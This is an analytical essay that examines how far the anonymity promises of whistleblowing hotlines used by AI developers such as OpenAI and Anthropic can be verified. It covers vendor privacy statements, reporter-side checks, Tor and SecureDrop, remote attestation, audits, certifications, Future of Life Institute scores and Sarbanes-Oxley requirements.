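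NAVEX adds that many people choose this option, citing as evidence that fewer than 12% of reports are made during business hours. The time of a report is weak evidence of which computer it came from, since people also take work laptops home. NAVEX must, however, record when reports arrive to calculate this percentage.

In another answer, NAVEX says its system "strips away Internet addresses so that anonymity is totally maintained". The system must receive an address before it can remove it, so this is again a claim about what NAVEX keeps. If true, it would protect a reporter against anyone who later obtained NAVEX's records, but not against her employer's network staff or a colleague who recognised her story. NAVEX is more candid about the last risk, warning reporters not to give themselves away with phrases such as "In my 33 years…".

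### A promise not to look

Some versions of the list, including the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *EthicsPoint FAQ*, add that EthicsPoint is "contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity". Others, including EthicsPoint's list for another customer, give the same answer about logs but omit this sentence.

NAVEX promises restraint with any information that could identify a reporter. That promise would be useful if NAVEX had such information, but it doesn't show that NAVEX has none, so it is closer to confidentiality than to anonymity.

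The promise is also narrow. It binds NAVEX but not the employer, which may have far better evidence. "Pursue" suggests an active search, so NAVEX could arguably obey a court order to hand over information it already had without breaking its promise. NAVEX also doesn't specify the other party to the contract. If it is the employer, as seems likely, the reporter may be unable to enforce the promise, and the employer might be able to release NAVEX from it.

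### NAVEX's privacy statement

In its *Privacy Statement* (2025), NAVEX says it may automatically collect IP addresses and other personal information from "users of the Applications" to help protect its systems and data. This statement is in the part about software NAVEX runs for customers, which covers EthicsPoint by name. In the questions and answers, NAVEX says it neither generates nor maintains connection logs with IP addresses.

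These two statements could both be true. NAVEX might check each IP address for signs of an attack and then discard it, or by "users" it might mean the compliance officers who log in to read reports. IP addresses are also missing from NAVEX's list of the personal information EthicsPoint may collect, which includes name, job location, department and the details of the incident. But the general sentence about IP addresses makes no exception for people who file reports. A reporter who read both documents would not know whether NAVEX collects her IP address.

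In a privacy statement updated in 2014, NAVEX Global (2013) told hotline reporters that it did not automatically collect "personally identifying information" from them. But the same statement described a visitor's IP address as "non-personally identifiable", so the assurance did not clearly rule out collecting IP addresses. NAVEX's 2025 statement counts IP addresses as personal information but no longer includes a separate assurance for hotline reporters.

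EQS promotes its own product by saying that "legacy platforms" collect IP addresses "for security". It does not name any competitor, but NAVEX gives essentially the same reason for this kind of practice.

NAVEX also says that its customers decide what personal information its software collects and how long NAVEX keeps it. NAVEX will follow a customer's instructions about that information unless the law prohibits it. This leaves open whether Larkfield could order NAVEX to start recording reporters' network addresses. Like EQS, NAVEX forwards people's requests for their data to the customer.

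NAVEX's documents do agree about cookies. The company's *Cookie Statement* (2025) says the public reporting forms use only cookies that the site needs to work, and none for tracking or advertising.

NAVEX may disclose personal information under a court order or subpoena, or in connection with an investigation of suspected illegal activity or "abuse of the Application". In a transparency report, NAVEX Global (2022) counted 8 requests for customer data from government bodies and 63 from private parties between 2010 and 2021. These figures cover all its products and are small for a company with thousands of customers. But when NAVEX complies with a request about a hotline report, the material it discloses may include how the reporter learned of the violation. Ruth learned of it in a meeting with eleven other people, so NAVEX could expose her to Larkfield's lawyers even without her network address.

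A reporter may also reveal her identity to the vendor. The accounting firm EY lets people who use its NAVEX hotline leave a personal email address to be notified when EY replies. NAVEX holds the address and doesn't include it in the report to EY. Someone whose address contains her name could therefore be anonymous to EY but not to NAVEX.

### OpenAI: "no way to access the metadata"

In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI tells employees who report anonymously through its Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The policy defines "we" as OpenAI and its subsidiaries, so this is a claim of anonymity towards OpenAI, based on its inability to see certain data. The claim doesn't cover the vendor, or a court or hacker who obtains the vendor's records.

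OpenAI does not name the vendor, but the policy links to openai.integrityline.com. EQS Group runs its own product site on integrityline.com and publishes *Security* there, so it is almost certainly the vendor.

EQS says it keeps no network addresses or device data, and if that is true, there is none for anyone to access. OpenAI says only that it cannot access such metadata, which would still be true if EQS logged everything and refused to share it. OpenAI may have chosen the weaker wording because it can vouch for its own access but not for EQS's servers. That would be reasonable, but it leaves an employee to work out that EQS is the vendor, find its promises and decide whether to believe them.

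OpenAI's inability may also depend on its contract. Under EQS Group's standard terms, the company processes data on the customer's documented instructions, and the customer can issue new ones at any time. OpenAI may have negotiated different terms, and an instruction to log reporters' addresses would conflict with the safeguards EQS lists. Still, OpenAI may have "no way" only under the present arrangement.

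"The metadata" presumably refers to data in the hotline system, but OpenAI may have plenty of other metadata on the laptops and networks its staff use. For example, the policy PDF gives the vendor's public address but also links to "go/integrity", a short address of the kind that companies run on their internal networks. An employee who clicked it would probably reach an OpenAI server before the vendor's, and that server could record who had clicked. An Anthropic employee has described finding that company's reporting policy through a similar internal link, though looking up a policy is less revealing than opening the hotline.

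OpenAI must also have some metadata from the hotline itself. It aims to acknowledge reports within two business days, so its compliance team needs to know at least roughly when each one arrived. The hotline also accepts spoken reports, and a voice can identify the speaker without any metadata.

The ban on seeking out anonymous reporters in OpenAI's 2024 policy was only a promise, but it covered every method, including comparing writing styles and checking who had opened a document. The 2026 claim covers only metadata. If OpenAI's security staff ran a report's text through the tool they reportedly use to trace press leaks, they would violate the 2024 ban without making the 2026 claim false.

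The 2026 policy retains a vaguer promise that OpenAI "will respect your request for anonymity" when someone raises an AI safety concern anonymously through the line. This might rule out a deliberate search, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The promise also appears only in the section on AI safety concerns, so an employee reporting fraud or harassment has no equivalent. OpenAI could have kept the old ban alongside the new claim, since the ban covered searches that the claim doesn't.

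### Anthropic: "cannot unmask"

Anthropic tells staff in its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it "cannot unmask" an anonymous reporter. The version it published in December 2025 limits this guarantee to reports made through NAVEX's tool, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unsigned note that an employee sends some other way.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic claims only that it cannot itself identify the reporter. But "unmask" is broader than "access the metadata". Taken literally, it covers identifying someone through network logs, writing style or a detail that only one person knew. Anthropic cannot rule all of that out, as its employee conceded in the online discussion about reports that only one person could have written. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer,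 then Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concerned that officer. A senior recipient may well know which few people worked on a particular test. Anthropic probably means only that NAVEX's tool will not reveal who the reporter is.

Even this narrower claim depends on NAVEX, and therefore on the unclear sentence about IP addresses in NAVEX's privacy statement. It may also depend on Anthropic, because NAVEX lets customers decide what personal information its software collects. If Anthropic could change that setting, "cannot" would partly mean that Anthropic has chosen not to.

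Anthropic (2023) says in its log of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy that it released a new version of the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and publicly on 24 March. The new version adds reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations. With more channels, it matters more which ones the anonymity guarantee covers, because an employee who asks an informal question first may have identified herself before she opens the anonymous tool.

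Anthropic has blanked out the vendor's name in the public copy of this version. Employees can presumably still see whose form they are using, but outsiders can no longer tell from the current policy which vendor's promises and privacy statement to read. Anthropic may have wanted to make the hotline harder to attack or impersonate. If so, the change achieves little unless Anthropic has also switched vendors, because the December version named NAVEX.

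Anthropic's log, last updated on 26 May 2026, lists no later version of the reporting policy. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision since January.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AIWI found that, as of December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies or nothing at all. None appears to have published a full policy since. Their staff may have access to more detailed policies.

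The companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire are too general to show how they protect anonymous reporters. Google DeepMind, for example, claimed "technical protections", which could mean an encrypted connection, deleted network addresses or something else. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a definite claim, so an outsider can at least identify what they have left unclear.

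### Which adversaries the claims cover

None of these companies promises unlinkability between separate cases. EQS and OpenAI say a reporter can answer questions without losing her anonymity, but this concerns messages within one case, which the inbox links by design. The cookie that NADA Germany describes would not connect two visits if the reporter closed her browser in between, but this is not a promise about reports. EQS also advertises AI that "recognizes patterns" in cases, which could help a compliance team notice that five reports concern the same manager, and perhaps that two of them read as if the same person wrote them.

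The table shows which adversaries each claim covers. "Not covered" means only that the company has made no claim about that adversary. "Unsupported" means that the claim as worded includes the adversary, but the reason the company gives for it does not apply to that adversary.

| Claim | Property | The vendor | The employer, using the vendor's records | The employer, using its own logs | A reader who recognises the content |
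|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQS Group: identity "cannot be traced by technical means" | Anonymity | Covered | Covered | Unsupported | Not covered |
| EthicsPoint: no connection logs with IP addresses | Anonymity | Covered | Covered | Unsupported | Not covered; warns the reporter |
| EthicsPoint, some versions: will not pursue identity | Restraint | Promises not to look | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
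| OpenAI, 2024: staff may not seek out identity | Restraint | Not covered | Promises not to look | Promises not to look | Deliberate searches only |
| OpenAI, 2026: "no way to access the metadata" | Anonymity | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Anthropic: "cannot unmask" | Anonymity | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |

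## What the reporter can verify alone

Ruth could read every document that EQS and NAVEX publish and still not know whether their promises are true. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process, so it matters who could check those promises and how.

### What counts as verifying

A party can verify a claim if, without relying on the claimant, it can get evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. Suppose Larkfield tells its staff that the hotline form needs no login. Ruth can open the form at home, and she would see a login page if the claim were false. If the form opens without one, she has good evidence for the claim that doesn't depend on Larkfield's word.

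The idea that a test must be able to come out differently to count as evidence is familiar in the philosophy of statistics, and *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) presents it as the "severity requirement" of Deborah Mayo and others. Passing a test supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed a flaw if there was one. For example, a smoke alarm's silence is not evidence of clean air if its battery is flat.

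The definition of "verifiable" also has to specify who can verify the claim. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. OpenAI's "no way to access the metadata" claim would qualify, since an insider could refute it by leaking a log. But an employee deciding whether to use the hotline has no such log, so she can't verify the claim. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims do not "admit verification" at all.

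Cryptographers who design electronic elections have long distinguished between what a voter can check and what anyone can check. *Receipt-Free Mix-Type Voting Scheme* (Sako and Kilian, 1995) draws this distinction for votes sent through a chain of mixes. In earlier designs, a sender could confirm only that his own message had arrived. Sako and Kilian called this individual verifiability. They added mathematical proofs that let anyone check afterwards that the mixes had handled every message correctly. They preferred this universal verifiability because it doesn't depend on other voters being vigilant.

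A hotline with a case number gives Ruth individual verifiability of delivery. She can log in and find a reply that only someone who had read her report could have written. But she can't tell from the reply whether her report is anonymous.

Elections have the same gap. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines both kinds of check in terms of whether ballots were collected and counted correctly. Neither lets a voter observe that nobody has decrypted her vote. She relies on encryption for that, and often on several trustees who each hold part of the key. If decrypting the ballots requires any three of five trustees, two dishonest trustees cannot do it alone.

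Checking can also weaken secrecy. Sako and Kilian point out that the extra data a voter uses to recognise his message can serve as a receipt, showing a coercer how he voted. Ruth's case number is also a receipt, because anyone who finds it on her phone with the password can open the report and conclude that she wrote it.

### The argument for a strong reading

On a strong reading of the 2024 letter, a process is not verifiably anonymous if its anonymity rests on the company's word. On this reading, the signatories wanted a process for people who don't trust their company, and an assurance that rests on the company's word is no use to them, so the evidence must come from the reporter's own checks or from an independent party.

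The premise about distrust is well supported. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that its signatories did not consider "bespoke structures of corporate governance" sufficient and that some of them feared retaliation. Saunders adds that employees may have reasons to distrust the company's governance, since otherwise they could use its normal channels.

However, distrust is rarely total. Ruth may distrust the managers who shortened the test and still think Tom is honest. She may also doubt that Larkfield will act on her concern, yet not expect it to try to unmask her. But she needs anonymity because she fears punishment, and Larkfield presumably already promises not to retaliate. If she doesn't believe that promise, she has little reason to believe the company's promise not to identify her. For an employee who trusts the company but fears one vindictive manager, the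 compliance department's word may be enough.

A specific promise from the company gives even a distrustful employee some evidence that the company intends to keep it, because publishing a false statement risks a lawsuit or an embarrassing leak. This evidence is weakest for the most damaging reports, when the company has the most to gain from breaking its promise. Even an honest promise doesn't show what a different executive will do months later.

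A further objection is that it would be odd to demand that every reporter audit a hotline, since everyone relies on assurances they can't check. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, air passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity. Passengers inspect nothing themselves. The example still favours outside evidence over the manufacturer's word, since a safety regime run entirely by the manufacturer would reassure far fewer people.

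Saunders also calls the letter's demands "principles, not laws", so "verifiably" may have meant little more than "credibly" to some signatories. But he wanted staff and the public to be able to tell whether a company is respecting the principles, and they can't if the company's own statement is the only evidence.

The argument therefore supports a more modest demand than the strong reading. Where a company would gain from identifying a reporter, the reporter should have more than the company's word to rely on. That could be outside evidence or an arrangement that keeps the reporter safe even if the company's claim is false, though the original argument leaves out the second possibility. The letter asks companies to "facilitate" a process, so a company could also publicise a channel that it doesn't control.

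### What Ruth can see from her side

Ruth can check some claims about a hotline by observing her screen, her device and the connections her browser makes.

| Claim | What Ruth can do | What she would notice if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| The form needs no login | Open it in a browser that isn't signed in to anything | A login page |
| The form works outside the company network | Open it at home | An error message |
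| The form's only cookie expires when the browser closes | Close the browser and look at the stored cookies | A cookie that is still there |
| The page doesn't connect to other companies | List its connections with the browser's developer tools | An unfamiliar address |
| The server stores no network addresses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compliance officers don't see the exact arrival time | Nothing | Nothing |
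| Nobody will try to identify her | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone acts on what they find |

The Anthropic employee who described finding the company's reporting policy through an internal link did some of this checking. The employee opened the vendor's form, stopped at the text box, and noted that the form was publicly accessible, so staff could use it from a personal device or after leaving the company. These facts are useful and don't depend on a company statement, but they concern only how a reporter gets into the system.

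Ruth should make these checks from home, because opening the form at the office would leave an entry in Larkfield's network log even if she submitted nothing.

She cannot check the vendor's logging in this way. Every request must give the server an address to send the page to, and the page looks the same whether the server then discards that address or saves it.

### Proving that no record exists

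A vendor that does discard network addresses would also find it hard to convince Ruth. It could show her an empty log folder, but the addresses might be in a backup or a firewall's records. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) explain in *Proving Erasure* that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup of ordinary data, because copying leaves no detectable trace. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) agree in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, and add that encrypting the data first does not fully solve the problem, because the key may leak or someone may later break the cipher.

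Quantum physics offers a partial way around this. In Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's protocol, the user stores a message as quantum states and scatters secret check bits among them. To prove deletion, the server measures all the states in a way that destroys the message but gives the correct values for the check bits. If the server has already read the message, it has disturbed some of the check bits. With 900 message bits and 100 check bits, a server that read 100 positions would pass less than 1% of the time, but one that read a single position would pass 95% of the time. Chung and colleagues describe later schemes with much stronger guarantees, and they greatly reduce the number of quantum bits needed for long messages.

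None of this would help with a hotline's connection logs. Ruth would need equipment for sending quantum states, and the vendor's server would still have to read her network address in ordinary form to reply.

She could instead send a harmless test report and wait to see whether anyone identifies her. If Tom stopped her in the corridor to discuss it, she would know that the channel had failed. But if no one approached her, she would have learned almost nothing, since a vendor that secretly logged her address would probably stay silent too.

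Suppose, using invented figures, that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor logs addresses, and a 2% chance that a vendor that logs them would reveal this after a test. If nobody reacts, her estimate should fall only from 50% to 49.5%. Twenty tests would be less than twenty times as informative, because a vendor with a reason to stay quiet after one test would still have that reason after the others. Larkfield also has little reason to unmask someone who complains about the canteen, so a test with such a complaint is weak evidence of how it would treat a report that could delay a product launch.

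The same limit applies to expert tests. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the servers that run AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices. Apple says these servers never store users' data. Each request includes a "one-time token" showing that the device may use the service. Dittmar and colleagues used the same token two to five times, which proved that the servers were not enforcing the single-use rule.

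They also found that answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests. This is evidence that the servers don't use old requests when they answer new ones. They had suggested that such a finding would amount to "proving privacy claims", but this goes too far, because a server that copied every request to a hidden archive and never consulted the archive would have given the same answers.

### Making the claim unnecessary

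Ruth can make the vendor's logs matter much less by writing the report on a computer that Larkfield has never managed and sending it from home through Tor, a free network that passes each connection through several volunteer-run relays. The first relay's operator can see her address but not which site she is visiting. The vendor can log only the last relay's address.

She still doesn't know whether the vendor keeps logs, but she no longer needs to. She now has to trust Tor's software and trust that nobody can watch both ends of her connection, but she doesn't have to trust Larkfield or a company it pays.

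SecureDrop, a system through which sources contact journalists, makes this precaution compulsory. More than 60 major newsrooms use it, according to the Tor Project. The Intercept, which runs its own SecureDrop, explains that sources can reach the system only over Tor, so even an attacker who took over the server could not learn their network addresses. A source can check part of this herself, because the site won't open in an ordinary browser, whereas she couldn't check a promise about logs.

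Hotline forms normally open in any browser, so Tor protects only reporters who know to use it. Someone who files from a work laptop because the company called the form anonymous gets no benefit from Tor. The form may also block Tor, as some websites do, though Ruth can find this out by trying.

Tor doesn't remove the clues in the PDF or in the report itself. Ruth could type out the relevant dates instead of attaching the file, but that would make her somewhat less credible, and Tom could still recognise her from what she wrote. The arrival time is less likely to identify her than before if Larkfield has no record of her connection to compare it with.

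She also has to repeat the precautions each time she checks for a reply. If she logs in from home even once without Tor, the vendor receives her home IP address under the same case number as everything she has written. Using Tor at the office could be worse than using an ordinary connection there, because few of her colleagues are likely to use it and Larkfield's network staff could see that she did.

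Tor also doesn't hide the report from whoever controls the server. The Intercept notes that an attacker on a SecureDrop server could read messages while they were briefly in memory, before the server encrypted them. Berra and colleagues' new protocol is meant to prevent this with end-to-end encryption, so messages are already encrypted when they reach the server. It also gives sources "message-level deniability", to reduce the evidence that someone could later use against them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which develops SecureDrop, planned to start integrating the protocol in 2026.

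### Published code

If a source's browser encrypts what she sends, she depends on the code the browser runs, which a website normally sends again at each visit. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* explains that the usual web encryption guarantees the code came unaltered from the server, but not that it is the code the developers published. Someone who controls the server could therefore send one person altered code that copies what she types, while everyone else gets the published code.

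Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for functions that store addresses or leak text, but it doesn't show that the vendor uses that code. Computers usually run a compiled version that people can't easily read, and two compilations of the same source often differ in small ways, such as the dates they contain. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the source, calculate a hash of the result and compare it with the hash of the program that the vendor distributes. If the hashes match, the program came from the published source, but the vendor could still run something else on its server.

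Dittmar and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind at Apple, which publishes some of its server code but does not provide reproducible builds. The published code checks the signature on a second, longer-lasting token that accompanies each request. When the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, the live servers still processed the request, so they were apparently not using the check.

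WEBCAT checks the code that runs in the reporter's browser. Developers sign a list of what their site should contain and enter it in a public log. A Firefox extension, still an early test version, compares the page with the list and refuses to load it if they differ. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* describes a similar prototype built into Firefox, which rejects code that a participating site has not publicly logged. A dishonest operator could still log harmful code, but researchers could then find it in the log. Neither tool can show what happens to Ruth's network address after it reaches the server.

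### Asking the server's chip

Remote attestation is evidence, signed by the server's hardware, of which program the server is running. Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, which run on Meta's servers but are meant to be unreadable to Meta. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes the system.

When the server starts, an AMD security processor calculates a hash of the basic software. That software checks the next layer against a hash it contains before loading it, and further checks cover the program that handles messages. When a user's phone connects, it sends a random number. The server replies with a report, signed by the AMD processor, that ties together the hashes, the random number and the server's encryption key. The phone checks the signature against AMD's certificates and checks that the hashes are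 in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If any check fails, the phone does not send the messages.

A hotline vendor could use the same method to show that its server runs a particular program, and researchers could read that program to see whether it saves addresses. No hotline vendor appears to offer this yet, and WhatsApp's experience shows that a lot could go wrong.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the security firm's pre-launch audit, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after the chip had calculated its hash. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load extra code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, the attestation reports did not yet include the phone's random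 number, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed both. In total, it fixed 16 problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

A valid report also identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Somebody has to study the program to determine that, and Meta releases its programs only to "eligible researchers". In its published audit findings, Trail of Bits rates outsiders' inability to reproduce the server software as a serious problem. The firm says Meta has made progress but full reproducibility is still difficult. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed the system, concluded that full verifiability would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation.

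The user also has to trust the chip makers. NCC Group notes that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies behind the system have "imperfect track records", and Trail of Bits warns that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. This matters because the vendor, or the company it rents machines from, has physical access to them. Apple reduces its dependence on any one manufacturer when it runs Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines. It says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent vendors.

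Other equipment handles a connection before it reaches the attested program, and that equipment could keep its own log of network addresses. Meta therefore sends connections through another company's relay, which receives the phone's address but can't read the messages. Apple uses a similar relay, and Dittmar and colleagues note that it protects users only as long as the relay's operator and Apple don't exchange address information. Attestation of Apple's servers can't rule out such an exchange. If a hotline used the same design, Ruth would have to trust two companies not to compare records, unless she also used Tor.

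Software would carry out these technical checks for Ruth. WhatsApp performs them automatically, but Meta also writes WhatsApp. A hotline would need checking software from someone other than the vendor or Larkfield. Ruth would also depend on specialists to examine the server's program. Her browser could refuse to connect to any program missing from the public log, but she could not tell from a log entry whether anyone had examined the program.

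## What an auditor or a regulator can verify on the reporter's behalf

Ruth cannot examine the vendor's server, but an accounting firm could check its logging settings for her, or a regulator could order the vendor to produce its records.

She would then have to trust the auditor instead of the vendor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor logs network addresses, and that a good auditor would discover this 80% of the time. A clean audit should lower her estimate to about 17%, whereas her own test report lowered it by only half a percentage point. But if she also thinks there is a 30% chance that the vendor kept the auditor away from the relevant systems, or that the auditor would have kept quiet about any logging, a clean audit lowers her estimate only to about 31%.

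The value of an audit depends on the auditor's access, competence and independence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets conditions on all three for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The reviewers must understand how safety tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly unredacted report and may publish criticism of it, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

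METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in two versions. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained how METR did the review. No AI developer appears to have commissioned a comparable public review of its hotline.

### What an inspection can settle

An auditor with access to the vendor's systems could answer several questions that the vendors' documents leave open. The settings would show whether the server records addresses, whether it removes file properties, and whether Tom sees the minute a report arrived or only the day. The contract would show whether Larkfield can instruct the vendor to start logging.

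The auditor could also find out who at Larkfield can open Ruth's report. According to EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*, customers can restrict caseworkers to particular countries and types of case and require a second person's approval for critical functions. Because each customer chooses its own settings, an audit of EQS's software does not show how OpenAI has configured its hotline.

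An auditor can test a no-logging claim by submitting a report from a known network address and then searching for that address in the web server's logs, the error logs, the firewall and the backups. Ruth could send the same report, but she couldn't search those systems.

An auditor could easily overlook the firewall and the backups. EQS Group says it blocks suspicious connections with a firewall and stores daily backups in different data centres for several years. This doesn't mean that EQS keeps reporters' addresses, but if the system recorded them by mistake for one day, a backup could preserve them for years after someone corrected the mistake.

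If the search finds nothing, the auditor has good evidence about the places searched on that day, but the vendor could turn on logging the following week. A history of settings changes would help the next auditor notice this, provided the vendor's staff can't edit the history.

A court can also change what a company keeps. In May 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A similar order could force a hotline vendor to stop deleting records, though this one did not concern OpenAI's hotline.

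Even a thorough auditor cannot rule out a hidden copy of the data, or find out what Tom has guessed from Ruth's wording. An audit of the vendor also normally leaves out Larkfield's own systems, which may hold the most useful clues to the reporter's identity. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports a former insider's statement that managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If Ruth took such a course a week before the report arrived, her manager would have a reason to suspect her that an audit of the vendor would not reveal.

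### What the certificates cover

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company identifies the risks to its information, chooses measures against them, and shows an outside certifier that it manages those measures properly. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. EQS says that it and its data centres are certified.

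The standard is meant to protect information from theft, loss and unauthorised changes. As the vendor's customer, Larkfield is authorised to read the reports, so a hotline could meet the standard and still show Tom the exact minute Ruth wrote.

The standard may even work against anonymity, because its list of possible measures includes keeping activity logs, and the accompanying guidance recommends recording network addresses to help investigate break-ins. A vendor may justify an exception for reporters, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether it has made one. To find out, Ruth would need the vendor's detailed list of measures, which companies seldom publish.

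In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a service provider's controls, such as its rules for who can open a database and when to delete data. The report always covers security, and the provider can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it gives some protection against a provider that follows them only on the day of the visit.

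The accountant tests the controls that the vendor has described. If the vendor lists a control that discards reporters' addresses, the accountant can test it, but otherwise the report may not mention those addresses at all. Vendors usually show these reports only to customers and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential, so Larkfield could read the report but Ruth probably couldn't.

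PwC's audit of Integrity Line followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work on matters other than financial accounts. EQS says the audit concerned the processing and protection of personal data. That could well include the promise not to log addresses, which EU law usually treats as personal data, so this audit is more relevant to Ruth than the ISO certificate. But EQS doesn't list what PwC tested, so she can't tell whether PwC tested that promise.

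In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. EQS says its testers look for common weaknesses in web applications and examine the system's encryption, design, login sessions and access rights. These tests help show whether a stranger could steal Ruth's report, but not whether Larkfield could identify her from information it is allowed to see.

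None of these certificates or tests requires anyone to check whether reporters are anonymous to their employer. To test this, twenty volunteers at Larkfield could each submit the same text through the hotline, so that the content couldn't identify the sender. The testers would receive everything Larkfield's compliance and security staff can see, including the network logs, and try to match each report to a volunteer.

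Matching reports to volunteers at random would get one right on average, however many volunteers took part, and four or more right only about 2% of the time. If the testers got twelve right, the channel would clearly be exposing its users. A score of one or two would be encouraging, but only for the devices and connections the volunteers used, and the content of a real report may still identify its author. No hotline vendor appears to have published a test like this.

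### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 out of 10 for "Anonymous Two-Way Reporting". xAI received 5, and the three Chinese companies it rated received 0. All eight received 0 for "Independent System Certification", which means regular outside audits of the whistleblowing system.

The institute worked from public documents and the companies' answers to its questionnaire, in which each company chose the description that best fitted its own policy. The scores of 10 therefore don't mean that anyone had tested the hotlines. xAI chose a description that specified no technical protections, which probably explains its score of 5.

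The evidence for Meta's perfect score of 10 is thin. Meta is not among the companies whose answers the Future of Life Institute published, so its score apparently rested on public documents alone. The institute noted that Meta's whistleblower policy was "not publicly retrievable", but that its code of conduct was public and a link to its hotline was available.

The zeros for certification may mean only that the institute found no information. Meta's and OpenAI's hotlines both have addresses on integrityline.com, so both companies probably use the product that PwC audited. However, an audit of the vendor's software would not meet the institute's criterion, which covers the effectiveness of a company's whole whistleblowing system, including how the company investigates reports and protects the people who make them.

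The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeated the assessment with evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic again scored 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, but OpenAI, Google and Meta fell to 0. Certification scores were still 0 for all nine companies, which now included Mistral.

Three companies are unlikely to have abandoned anonymous reporting in seven months. Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year. AIWI had counted anonymous two-way communication among the strengths of OpenAI's older policy. OpenAI's newer, longer policy still offered an anonymous line, and the company again chose the questionnaire answer that claimed technical protections.

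The institute used the same wording for the criterion both times and did not explain the new scores. Its assessors may have applied the words "fully anonymous" more strictly, or the table may contain a mistake. Google's confidentiality score rose from 2 to 8 over the same period, although Google had reported no changes. Scores that change this much while the policies stay the same are poor evidence of how well a hotline conceals a reporter's identity.

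### Anthropic's promised reviews

Anthropic has promised more outside checking than the other developers. In its December 2025 reporting policy, it committed to "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews" of compliance. AIWI called this the first public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company, but had no details about what Anthropic would measure. AIWI found no information about monitoring in OpenAI's January 2026 policy.

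The Responsible Scaling Policy also provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. These include a process for anonymous reports, a choice of recipients, and quarterly updates to the board. A reviewer could confirm that the process exists and that the board received its updates.

But Anthropic limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Whether the company could identify an anonymous reporter is probably an outcome, so a reviewer could find Anthropic fully compliant without checking it. The policy also sets independence conditions for reviewers of risk reports but does not apply them to this review.

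Anthropic does not appear to have published results from any test or outside review of its hotline. On its Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes the anonymous channel and lists an outside certificate for its management of AI systems, but gives no hotline results. Anthropic also requires suppliers that hold its data to undergo independent security audits. This requirement presumably covers the hotline vendor, but a security audit can leave out anonymity, as the certificates do. AIWI says Anthropic has shared some information about use of its whistleblowing system, but only informally, during a review with METR.

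AIWI wants AI companies to publish figures on their whistleblowing systems and, ideally, the results of recurring outside audits. None of the six developers on its campaign page published such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Figures like these would help outsiders judge whether staff use a channel, but they are weak evidence that it is anonymous. A high share of anonymous reports might mean that employees trust the technology, or that they don't trust the company with their names. AIWI also suggests publishing the percentage of whistleblowers who leave after reporting. A company shouldn't be able to calculate this for anonymous reporters, because it would need to know who they are.

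### What the law requires of an anonymous channel

Section 301 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of companies listed on American stock exchanges to set up procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. A report like Ruth's about a shortened safety test would normally fall outside this requirement.

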